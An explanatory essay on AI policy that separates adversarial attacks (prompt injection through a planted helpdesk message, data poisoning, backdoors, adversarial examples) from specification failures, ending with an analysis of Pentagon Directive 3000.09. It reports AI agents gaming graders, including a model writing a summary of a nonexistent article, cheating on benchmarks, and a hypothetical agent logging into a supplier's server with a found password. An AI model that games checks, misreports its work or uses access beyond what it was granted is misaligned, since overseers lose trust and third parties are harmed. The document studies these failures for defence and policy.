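# The conflation of adversarial attack and specification failure in AI policy

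## Attack and specification failure defined

An adversarial attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate act by an opponent that makes the system fail, through its inputs, its training data, its components or access to it. A specification failure occurs when the objective a system received or learned differs from what its makers or users intended, and it requires no opponent. Defence directives, national AI strategies and cybersecurity frameworks often use one word for both, such as "failure", "robustness" or "security". Whether that does any harm depends on how different the two are.

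### The objective: intended, written and learned

An objective is a system's goal, stated in a form that a computer can score. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, the objective is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does. Reinforcement learning is the training method that adjusts an agent to increase those numbers. In this field, a policy is the agent's way of acting in every situation it may meet.

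Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a server and tells it to maximise uptime, the hours during which the server runs. (The example adapts one in the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.) Each week brings one security update that fixes a known flaw in the server's software, and installing it requires a restart that takes the server down for an hour. The agent therefore scores 167 in a week when it installs the update and 168, the full number of hours, in a week when it doesn't. The company did not intend to reward skipping updates. It wants a server that is both running and secure against intruders, and if asked, it would have counted a week with an open flaw as equivalent to, say, 10 lost hours.

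| Agent's choice | Written objective: hours up | Intended objective: hours up, less 10 for an open flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | 167 | 167 |
| Leave the flaw unpatched | 168 | 158 |

The figure of 10 is invented and little hangs on it. At any price above one hour the company is better off patching.

The intended objective exists only in people's heads. The written objective is what they put into the reward function or the instructions. The learned objective is the one that training instilled. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed that the learned objective can differ from the written one even when the written one is right. Nobody can read a learned objective directly off a neural network, so the paper infers it from behaviour, and counts a system as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. Analytics India Magazine reported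 that a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind drew a similar distinction between "ideal", "design" and "revealed" specifications, where the revealed specification is the system's behaviour.

### Adversarial attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a vocabulary of attacks. An adversarial example is an input modified so that a deployed model misclassifies it or misbehaves. An attacker might change the version number that the server reports so that the agent mistakes an outdated program for a current one. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and could add a few hundred invented records of servers that patches had ruined. A backdoor is a poisoned model's hidden response to a particular pattern, so the agent works normally until a certain string appears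 in a file. Prompt injection exploits the way applications built on language models combine untrusted text with the operator's instructions. Because the model receives both as one stretch of text, it may treat a sentence hidden in a supplier's email as an instruction. An attacker with access to the model itself can also tamper with its parameters, the numbers set by training, which NIST calls model poisoning.

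All of these involve a search for whatever does the most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search down for image classifiers:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the photograph, choosing the one that raises the loss most from S, the set of changes the attacker can make. Mądry and colleagues searched for this change in small steps. Each step adjusts δ in a direction that raises the loss, then brings it back into S if it has moved outside, and the steps repeat until the loss levels off. The defender trains the model on the resulting pictures. Under the strongest attacks tested,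 networks trained this way still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of small colour images. The method aims to guarantee robustness only against changes in S.

The formula also describes poisoning and injection if training records or messages replace pixels. For the server agent, S is the set of messages that an outsider can expose it to, and L is the number of hours, on the intended measure, that the company loses through the agent's choice. Real attackers seldom optimise this precisely. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. The formula gives the worst case, which a defender has reason to plan for.

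### Specification failure

A specification failure also comes out of a search, but here the system's own training or planning does the searching, and it maximises a proxy, a written objective that stands in for the intended one. Write Ĵ(π) for the score of a policy π on the proxy, and J(π) for its true value. The optimiser picks

π̂ = the policy with the highest Ĵ(π)

and the failure consists in J(π̂) falling short of what some other available policy would have achieved. On the server, π̂ leaves the flaw open. It scores 168, and its true value is 158 when 167 was to be had. The definition in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) works with the gap between the proxy and the true reward, which here is zero hours for patching and 10 for not patching. The optimiser goes straight to the choice that the proxy overrates.

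Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the condition that makes this possible. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the true value. The server satisfies the condition, since 167 < 168 and 167 > 158.

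An obvious repair is to add a penalty for unpatched flaws to the written objective, but an inaccurate penalty works only in some cases. With a penalty of 2 hours, the agent scores 166 for leaving the flaw and 167 for patching it, so it patches. When an update takes five hours to install, the repaired proxy gives 163 for patching and 166 for not patching, so the agent goes back to skipping updates, even though the true values are 163 and 158. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, the proxy and the true reward will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of the two rewards is constant. The proof does not show that training will find such a pair, and they concede that their definition is conservative.

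*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts an outcome as reward hacking only if it is worse than the outcome of a baseline policy, meaning the ordinary way of doing the job. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is a short total commute. Self-driving cars that maximise average speed block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while cars on the ramps stand still, and commuters fare worse than they do under typical human driving. In the server example, an administrator who patches every week achieves 167, and the agent's 158 falls below that. Whether the agent's behaviour counts therefore depends on the choice of baseline. If the administrator had never patched, the agent would only have matched the old practice, and under this definition there would be no reward hacking, even if the company was still not getting what it wanted.

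In these examples the written objective is at fault. Researchers call such behavior specification gaming, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes as satisfying the literal objective but not its intent. The paper treats "reward hacking" as a close relative that exploits the reward signal or the means of evaluation. Specification gaming is only one form of specification failure, because a system can learn the wrong objective even when the written one is correct. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it a reward.

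The same failure could happen with the server. Suppose the company writes the 10-hour charge into the objective but trains the agent only on patches that need no restart. "Keep the server patched and running" and "never restart the server" would then earn the same reward in every training week. The company would find out which one the agent had learned only when a patch first needed a restart.

### The no-opponent test

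Now suppose that the objective includes the charge and that training went well. The agent compares 167 with 158 and patches. An attacker who wants the flaw to stay open sends the helpdesk a message, which the agent reads along with everything else, saying that automatic updates on this machine must stay off until further notice. If the agent treats the message as an order, it disables the updates. The company is nine hours worse off on the intended measure, as it was with the badly written objective. The log entry is also identical. It records that the agent's own account switched off the setting, under permissions that the company had granted, but not why.

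The two cases differ in whether the failure would still occur without an attacker. Checking this is the no-opponent test. Without the planted message, the agent with the sound objective installs the patch, while the agent that maximises raw uptime still disables updates. An engineer can approximate the test by replaying the week without the outside messages, if someone kept the agent's inputs and objective as well as its actions. The test concerns the agent's conduct, not the damage that may follow. An intruder may later enter through the unpatched flaw, but the intruder did not cause the agent to leave it unpatched. The test does not clearly classify some cases, such as an attack that exploits a badly written objective.

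In a specification failure, the system remains competent but uses its competence for the wrong purpose. Not every failure that occurs without an attacker is of this kind. Disks can break on their own, for example. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view of its surroundings upside down, the agent got stuck in one place, which they class as a failure of capability.

Experiments show that current systems often game their specifications with no attacker present. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but was not what developers or users intended. Every frontier model tested gamed at least some of the time in a majority of the eight settings. In one setting, a model had to complete a batch of written tasks, one of which was an empty file. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet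 3.7 read the grading code, which made only a loose check of the answers' format, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. The paper also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming was between 32% and 170% more frequent after the training in every pair, which points to a cause inside the development process.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent agents on assignments that called for honest work but included a way to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%. The planted files contained no instruction to cheat, and in the software tasks the only temptation was the existing fix in the project's version history, which agents sought out in between 0% and 68% of tasks. This counts against the objection that researchers who plant a temptation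 are a kind of adversary. Because the situations were built to offer an opportunity to cheat, the scores are not rates for everyday use, but they do show that the behaviour occurs without an attacker.

### Safety and security

Engineers have long made a similar distinction between safety, which is protection from unintentional harm, and security, which is protection from intentional harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines a safe system as one that avoids unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks. It explicitly classifies specification errors and misaligned objectives as safety problems.

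In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob computes the number again on arrival. The checksum catches accidental errors but not tampering by Eve, who can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve lacks. Security tools can be just as useless against a safety failure. A valid authentication code on the command to disable updates proves that the agent sent it, but the code would be valid whether the agent's objective was wrong or an attacker's message had misled it.

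People use "safety" and "security" more loosely than the definitions suggest. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter, and that some researchers include resistance to attack in safety. Safety is also broader than specification failure because it includes software bugs and ordinary malfunctions. The two words are therefore only a rough guide to cause, and the no-opponent test is a better one.

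The two traditions also start their analysis in different places. A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. NIST's vocabulary classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from that of a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the model, to that of a "black-box" attacker, who can do little more than send it queries. A hazard analysis, the corresponding tool of safety engineering, starts from a dangerous condition and works back to its possible causes. For the server, a threat model might list a criminal group that wants access and can write to the helpdesk. A hazard analysis would begin with "the server runs with a known flaw" and list among the causes a failed download, a forgetful administrator and an objective that rewards uptime alone. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*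 (2024) attributes much of the gap between the two research communities to this difference. It also finds that measures that make language models safer reduce accidental harm but are not robust enough against adversaries.

Information security traditionally protects three properties of data and systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read them, integrity means that nobody alters them improperly, and availability means that they work when users need them. The NIST vocabulary keeps availability and integrity, calls confidentiality "privacy", and defines violations of the first two as deliberate interference. The planted message fits as a violation of the agent's integrity. The agent that maximises raw uptime is harder to classify, because nobody has read or altered anything without permission and the system was available for all 168 hours.

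The cause matters because it affects how likely the failure is, how to fix it and who is responsible. An attack requires someone with a motive and an opening, and attackers adapt to defences. The uptime agent's specification failure occurs every week that there is a patch, on every server where the company installs the agent, even if nobody intends harm. To stop the attack, the company must filter what the agent reads or restrict what it may switch off without approval, whereas fixing the specification failure requires rewriting the objective or retraining the agent. An agent whose messages are filtered will still skip patches unprompted, and the 10-hour penalty won't keep it from obeying strangers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) groups the risks of advanced AI by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. The attacker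 and whoever left the helpdesk channel open are responsible for the attack, while the people who wrote the objective and trained the agent on it are responsible for the specification failure.

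## Cases that do not fit the distinction neatly

Each failure in the server example had one easily identified cause, but other cases are harder to classify. An attacker may plant a fault months before anything goes wrong, and some failures require both an attacker and a badly specified objective.

### Where the cause lies and whether it is hostile

Research on dependable computing has long sorted the causes of malfunctions more finely. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls these causes faults and classifies them from eight viewpoints. Each viewpoint has two options, which gives 256 possible combinations, and the paper lists 31 as likely. Two of the viewpoints are enough to make a useful grid: whether the fault lies inside or outside the system, and whether someone introduced it to do harm.

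| | Hostile | Not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the system | A backdoor in the model | A reward that counts only uptime |
| Outside the system | A planted helpdesk message | An update that takes five hours to install |

As the grid shows, whether the cause of a failure is inside or outside the model does not determine whether the failure is an attack or a design flaw. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier of American road signs that researchers built to read a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign carried a special sticker. The fault was in the model itself, but in a real case an attacker would have put it there. The paper also describes two agents that learned to reach a goal without touching lava in a simulated world. They failed to avoid the lava after the researchers moved it slightly, an external change made without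 any intent to cause harm.

The grid uses "hostile" rather than "deliberate" because a deliberate choice need not be hostile. Avižienis and colleagues separate the two because engineers often knowingly accept a weakness to save money or keep a system fast. The company may have known that uptime was a crude measure and chosen it because it was easy to count, which would make the choice deliberate but not hostile.

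The words "safety" and "security" do not match the grid's categories exactly. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found inconsistencies and overlaps in how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications sectors define them. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, describe the resulting framework as separating the words by both origin and consequence. In it, safety concerns accidents that may damage the environment, and security concerns malicious attacks that may harm the system as well. The no-opponent test distinguishes cases only by origin.

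Siva Kumar and colleagues also sorted failures by origin. They listed 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a result that is formally correct but unsafe. The definition of unintentional failure fits reward hacking and another item on the list, a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving a box. It fits less well when an image classifier gets worse in fog, since a wrong label is not formally correct. The unintentional category is therefore broader than specification failure. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which cites this taxonomy, counts reward hacking as an unintentional failure and then names the inadequate specification of values as "another area of failure", although both come from a gap between the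 written objective and the intended one.

Investigators who look only for a break-in will miss hostile cases. Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that seven of the 11 attacks involve no breach of access rights in the usual technical sense, because the attacker sends queries or data just as a customer would. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, which allowed users' messages to corrupt what it said. They class this as poisoning, but *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* places Tay in a grey area, because casual users may provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun.

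Under the definition of attack used here, users' aim matters more than their motive. Someone who feeds a chatbot insults to see whether it will repeat them is an opponent, even if they act out of boredom, because they are trying to make it misbehave. Someone who swears at it out of habit is not an opponent, although the log could contain the same words in both cases.

### Adversarial examples and useful patterns

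In an adversarial attack on an image classifier, somebody alters a picture so that the classifier gets it wrong, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the training objective is partly to blame. Standard training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can change the classifier's answer by altering those faint patterns to indicate a different label.

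Their definitions make this exact. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature f be any number that a computer can calculate from the picture x. Then

f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0

f is robustly useful if the average of the lowest y·f(x + δ), over all δ in S, is at least some γ > 0

where S is again the set of changes that the attacker can make. Take a faint texture in the fur for which y·f averages 0.3, and let the attacker be able to shift it by 0.5. The worst case is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the texture now points to the wrong animal. The shape of the ears might average 0.6 and shift by only 0.1, which leaves 0.5. (The figures are invented.) Both features help on ordinary pictures, and the standard training loss draws no distinction between them.

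To find out whether real photographs contain such textures, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, and picked a new label at random for each image. They made tiny changes to each image until an ordinary classifier assigned it the new label, then filed it under that label. To a person, a picture filed under "ship" might still plainly show a dog. A new classifier trained on this collection nevertheless reached good accuracy on unaltered images with their true labels. Only the tiny changes connected the pictures to their labels during training, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of ships.

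In the reverse experiment, researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant model relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy even under attack, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that networks trained without the fragile features also became less accurate on natural images.

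Without the attacker, the picture would be unaltered and the classifier would label it correctly, so the failure counts as an attack under the no-opponent test. But the remedy is to change the objective, as one would for a specification failure. Mądry and colleagues did this by training their networks on the worst-case loss. The remedy matches the cause more neatly in the server example.

Whether the classifier also has a specification failure depends on what its makers wanted. If they wanted correct labels on ordinary photographs, it does what they intended. But if they wanted it to recognise cats by the same features people use, accuracy was only a proxy for that goal, and the classifier learned the wrong thing even if nobody ever attacks it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a "misalignment" between the human notion of robustness and the geometry of the data.

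Later work disputes how much the faint patterns explain. Ilyas and colleagues concede that Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that do not exploit them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* questions whether the patterns are real aspects of the world, and reports that people who looked at images from two methods of attack agreed with the machine's labels well above chance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the original claim in its title and compares the features across training methods. A pattern that helps under only one method may reflect the training task more than what cats look like. The test still gives the same result for an altered picture, because the classifier labels the unaltered one correctly.

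The same weakness can also cause failures without an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues list "natural adversarial examples", unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong and that researchers find by searching for hard cases. Under the test, these are not attacks. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, a defence against attacks can also make a classifier substantially more robust to ordinary image corruption, even after attackers have learned to bypass it.

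### An opponent who exploits a bad metric

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people aim at it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of the law includes a variety in which an opponent exploits someone else's proxy measure.

The server can fail in this way. Under the company's inaccurate 2-hour penalty, the agent installs one-hour updates but skips five-hour ones. An attacker who learns this can make the agent skip an update without planting a false message, by flooding the server with junk requests that slow the installation down.

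| Penalty in the written objective | Update takes 1 hour | Attacker stretches it to 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Patch 167, skip 166: the agent patches | Patch 163, skip 166: the agent skips |
| 10 hours | Patch 167, skip 158: the agent patches | Patch 163, skip 158: the agent patches |

The agent makes the wrong choice in only one of the four cells. It would have patched without the attacker, so the failure counts as an attack under the no-opponent test. But it would also have patched if the written penalty had been right. The failure needed both causes, so calling it an attack is true but incomplete. Asking whether the failure would still occur if the objective were correct reveals the other cause.

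The attacker mainly makes the failure more frequent. An honest five-hour update would cause the same failure, but if one happens only every 200 weeks, the company's testers may never see it, whereas the attacker can arrange one every week. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* makes the general point that an attacker may be able to trigger every time a failure that happens by accident once in a million times. Lin and colleagues approach the same dependence from the defender's side, treating an AI system that trusts its inputs too readily, because of a misaligned objective, as having a safety flaw that makes prompt injection easier.

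### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data may have stopped being involved long before the system fails. In a 2018 experiment described by Siva Kumar and colleagues, researchers tampered with the training data of a model that sets doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by 75.06% for half of the patients. The model was a regression model, which is far simpler than an agent, and the experiment is old, so these figures don't show how much poisoned data it would take to compromise a current language model.

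Poisoned training data can also change what an agent pursues. An attacker might add fake episodes to the server agent's training data in which skipping a patch earned the highest scores. Although the company wrote the correct 10-hour charge into the objective, the agent learns to skip patches, and it does so competently every week without further action by the attacker.

This case is an attack, because the opponent acted during training and an agent trained on clean data would have installed the patch. An engineer who replays the week without the outside messages will see the agent skip the patch again and may wrongly conclude that the company specified its objective badly. The no-opponent test therefore has to remove opponents from the system's whole history. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such cases by dividing a system's life into development and use, and they count logic bombs and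 trapdoors among the malicious faults that arise in development.

Replaying a week takes little computing, but retraining a large model takes a lot, so investigators will often have to rely on records of where the data and the model came from. Those records can be poor. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a check of a public collection of models for Caffe, a machine-learning toolkit. One model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, did not match the one its makers had published, and 22 models had no fingerprint at all. A mismatch is evidence of tampering, but a match shows only that nobody has changed the file since publication, not what was in the training data.

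The attack makes the agent learn the wrong objective, so the repair resembles that for a specification failure. The company has to clean the data and retrain the agent. Filtering the agent's messages will not help, and searching that week's logs will not reveal an intruder.

### An agent that breaks into someone else's system

In another version of the example, the server agent has strict orders to install every patch on the day it appears, but the company's licence for downloading patches has lapsed. The agent finds an old password for a supplier's server in a file, logs in and takes the patch from there. Nobody has attacked or tampered with the agent. Each step uses a permission that the company granted, such as reading files or opening network connections, but the supplier has not granted the agent any permission.

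For the company, this is a specification failure, because the written objective did not penalize using other people's accounts and no opponent acted on the agent. For the supplier, it is an intrusion, and its server would have been fine without the intruder. The no-opponent test therefore gives different answers for the two systems, so anyone applying it must first say which system failed.

It is unclear whether the agent is an opponent of the supplier. Avižienis and colleagues define intruders as malicious entities, human or not, that try to exceed their authority. The agent exceeded its authority but did not aim to do harm, so it meets half of the definition. An attack in the sense used here requires a deliberate act to make a system fail, and taking a patch does not obviously qualify. The answer makes no difference to the supplier's defences, which have to stop the login either way.

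*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separating the two ideas in Chinese technical vocabulary, repeats a formula from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety is about the harm a system does to its environment, and security is about the harm the environment does to the system. Under this formula, the same login is a safety failure for the company and a security failure for the supplier. The formula does less well with the planted helpdesk message if the message leads to harm outside the company, because the environment and the system have then harmed each other. Because the formula classifies failures by the direction of harm, it cannot replace a question about cause.

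### Erratic behaviour

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, requested public comment on the security of AI agents and named three new kinds of risk: adversarial attacks, backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. The request described these uncompromised models as gaming their specifications or otherwise pursuing misaligned objectives. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) objects that an agent need not be misaligned to be a threat, because it may behave differently each time it runs.

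In a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs, researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also varied the wording, the data formats and the faults in the surrounding software. Agents often coped well with a real fault, such as a connection that timed out, but failed when a request was reworded. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally, and larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones. The study predates the agents now in use.

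The submission gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. This is not an attack, because no opponent is present. It is not clearly a specification failure either, because the objective was the same in all five attempts and so cannot by itself explain the different answers. Avižienis and colleagues use a separate term, "erratic failure", for a service that keeps running but delivers erratic results.

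Leaving out the consistent treatment that the airline wanted is not enough to make the objective a bad specification. If every unwanted result counted as one, the term would cover broken disks too. It is more useful to ask whether a correct objective would fix the problem, although the answer here is uncertain. The Princeton researchers observe that calibration, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success, has improved in recent models while consistency has not, and they suggest that developers have not yet made consistency a goal of training. If rewarding consistency fixed the refunds, the objective would have been partly at fault.

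Attackers can also exploit erratic behaviour. If an agent wrongly approves 60% of invalid claims at random, a customer who is owed nothing and submits a claim three times has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of at least one approval. Researchers at Princeton University call this inconsistency a security vulnerability for a similar reason, because the agent enforces access rules unevenly. An honest customer who applies once may also get the wrong answer, without any attack.

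### The objection that the distinction collapses

With so many mixed cases, one might doubt that the distinction is worth keeping. Ladkin (2015) gives one reason for doubt in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. When something makes a system do what its owners do not want, the system's own properties determine the consequences in exactly the same way whether the cause was accidental or deliberate. For example, once the server agent has skipped the patch, the flaw is equally exploitable whoever or whatever caused the agent to skip it.

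According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can usually harm a system only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that lets the external one in. On this view, every successful attack is also a design failure, and an engineer could list the weaknesses without using the word "attack".

Ladkin's observation is correct about consequences, but it doesn't address how often the failure will happen or who can stop it, which both depend on the cause. The argument from vulnerabilities is weaker than it seems, because a vulnerability need not be in the objective. Avižienis and colleagues' typical example is a programming mistake, such as failing to check the length of an input. In the case of the planted helpdesk message, the vulnerability was in the channel, and the agent's objective was sound.

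*Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) also separates security from safety by whether there is a malicious adversary, but one incident can have both malicious and accidental causes. Li and Hankin analyse a hypothetical pipeline in which a pump and a valve must shut down when a sensor reports abnormal pressure. An attacker jams the connections that carry the shutdown command, and the backup fails because a security patch has accidentally blocked it. Either protection would have worked on its own, so the failure required both the attack and the faulty patch. A form that made investigators choose between "attack" and "accident" would leave out one of these causes.

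The distinction is therefore useful for sorting causes but not incidents. Sorting causes still requires facts that may be missing, such as what Tay's users were trying to do, and agreement on what the system was for. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", because a system may meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users.

For the stretched update, listing both causes changes what the company does next. If it blocks the junk traffic but leaves the penalty at 2 hours, the agent will skip the next update that really takes five hours. If it corrects the penalty but ignores the traffic, the agent will patch every time, but the attacker can still cause four hours of downtime a week. Requiring a person to approve every skipped patch would catch the wrong choice in either case, which is one reason some people consider the sorting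 unnecessary. But it would not stop the junk traffic or correct the penalty.

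## How defence directives and national strategies describe AI failure

A policy document on AI risk can relate adversarial attack and specification failure in four ways. In merging, the document uses one term for both without distinguishing them. In absorption, it names specification failure but treats it only as a kind of security risk. In omission, it covers attack but not specification failure. In separation, it names both as different problems.

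| Pattern | Planted helpdesk message | Agent that maximises raw uptime |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | A failure | A failure |
| Absorption | A security risk | A security risk that involves no attacker |
| Omission | A security risk | Not recorded |
| Separation | An attack | A specification failure |

A long document can follow one pattern in its definitions and another in its requirements, so the wording of each passage matters more than a single label for the whole document.

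### The definition of failure in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated them. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a failure is a real or apparent loss of intended functions, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". A list of possible causes follows, which mixes several kinds:

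- Enemy action: cyber attacks or infiltration into the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures. (Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one.)
- No enemy needed: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions and software coding errors.
- Either: degraded communications and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

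The directive lists all of these causes in one sentence, without grouping them. Specification failure is not on the list. The closest item is coding errors, but a coding error is a mistake in implementing a specification, and code that correctly implements a badly chosen objective contains no such mistake. The definition still covers this case because the list is open-ended and because the definition uses the word "intended". A weapon with a bad objective does not perform as intended, even though it performs as designed.

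Suppose that an automatic gun protects an army depot from enemy drones, and that the army's own supply drones fly over the same depot. The gun estimates the probability p that an approaching drone is hostile. Its makers trained it on a score of 1 for every hostile drone destroyed and 0 for everything else, so firing earns p on average and holding fire earns nothing. The gun therefore fires at any drone with the slightest chance of being hostile. The army, if asked, would have charged 9 points for the loss of a friendly drone. On that objective, firing is worth

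p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. (The figures are invented.) When a supply drone arrives and p is 0.2, the gun with the crude score shoots it down, whereas a gun with the right objective would hold fire, since firing is worth −7. An enemy could defeat the better gun by broadcasting false identification signals that push its estimate up to 0.95.

In both cases the army loses a supply drone to its own gun, and both count as a "failure". Both are also "unintended engagements", the directive's other central term, which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Neither term distinguishes between their causes, so the definition is a case of merging.

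### Revisions since 2012

The list of causes is older than modern machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contained it in almost the same words and did not mention AI. The Pentagon amended the directive in May 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, had said in May 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that the new version did not radically change the old one.

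A few smaller edits bear on the distinction between adversarial attack and specification failure. The 2012 text required weapons to be robust against unintended engagements and "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", but most later mentions in that text dropped "to unauthorized parties". The shortened phrase could also describe a weapon that escapes its operators with no enemy involved. The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which excludes that case.

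Another edit had the opposite effect. Both versions require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed in. The 2012 version attributed it to the effects of complex operational environments on the system. The 2023 version does not specify a cause, so it also covers behaviour that a system learned in training.

The 2023 revision of the directive also added a sentence to the definition of failure. Minimising failure now means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean eliminating risk "by never engaging targets". Without that sentence, a weapon that never fired would meet the goal perfectly. The addition addresses the problem of specification gaming, in which following an objective such as "minimise failures" literally defeats its purpose. However, it applies to the people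 who build and approve weapons, and the directive has no matching rule for the scores used to train a weapon.

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including one that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still listed revision of the directive's review requirements among proposed remedies in *Winning by the Rules*, which suggests that the 2023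 text was still in use then.

The debate over the update has focused more on speed and the definition of an autonomous weapon than on the causes of failure. A commentary in Just Security describes terms for different kinds of weapon, such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems, as "routinely conflated".

### What the directive requires for each cause

Most of the directive's requirements are specific, which they would not be if it merged the causes of failure throughout. The directive does not explicitly match requirements to causes, but it is usually clear which cause each requirement addresses.

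| Cause of failure | Requirement in the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Enemy cyber attacks | Cybersecurity in the design, and repeated cyber testing |
| Tampering and infiltration | Anti-tamper mechanisms |
| Jamming, spoofing, decoys | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt; AI that resists attacks and spoofing |
| Malfunctions and coding errors | System safety engineering; checks of hardware and software, with new tests after changes |
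| Human error, faulty interaction | Training, readable controls, clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Unanticipated situations | Analysis of emergent behaviour; monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |

An engineer who works through this list would handle an enemy's false signals differently from a programmer's mistake. The Department of Defense's requirements therefore separate attacks from ordinary malfunctions fairly well.

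The directive gives less attention to specification failure than to adversarial attack. It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within limits of time, area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intend, and otherwise to stop or consult the operator. These limits can reduce the effects of a gap between the written and the intended objective, but they don't correct the objective itself. A gun defending a depot could stay within them and still shoot down a friendly supply drone.

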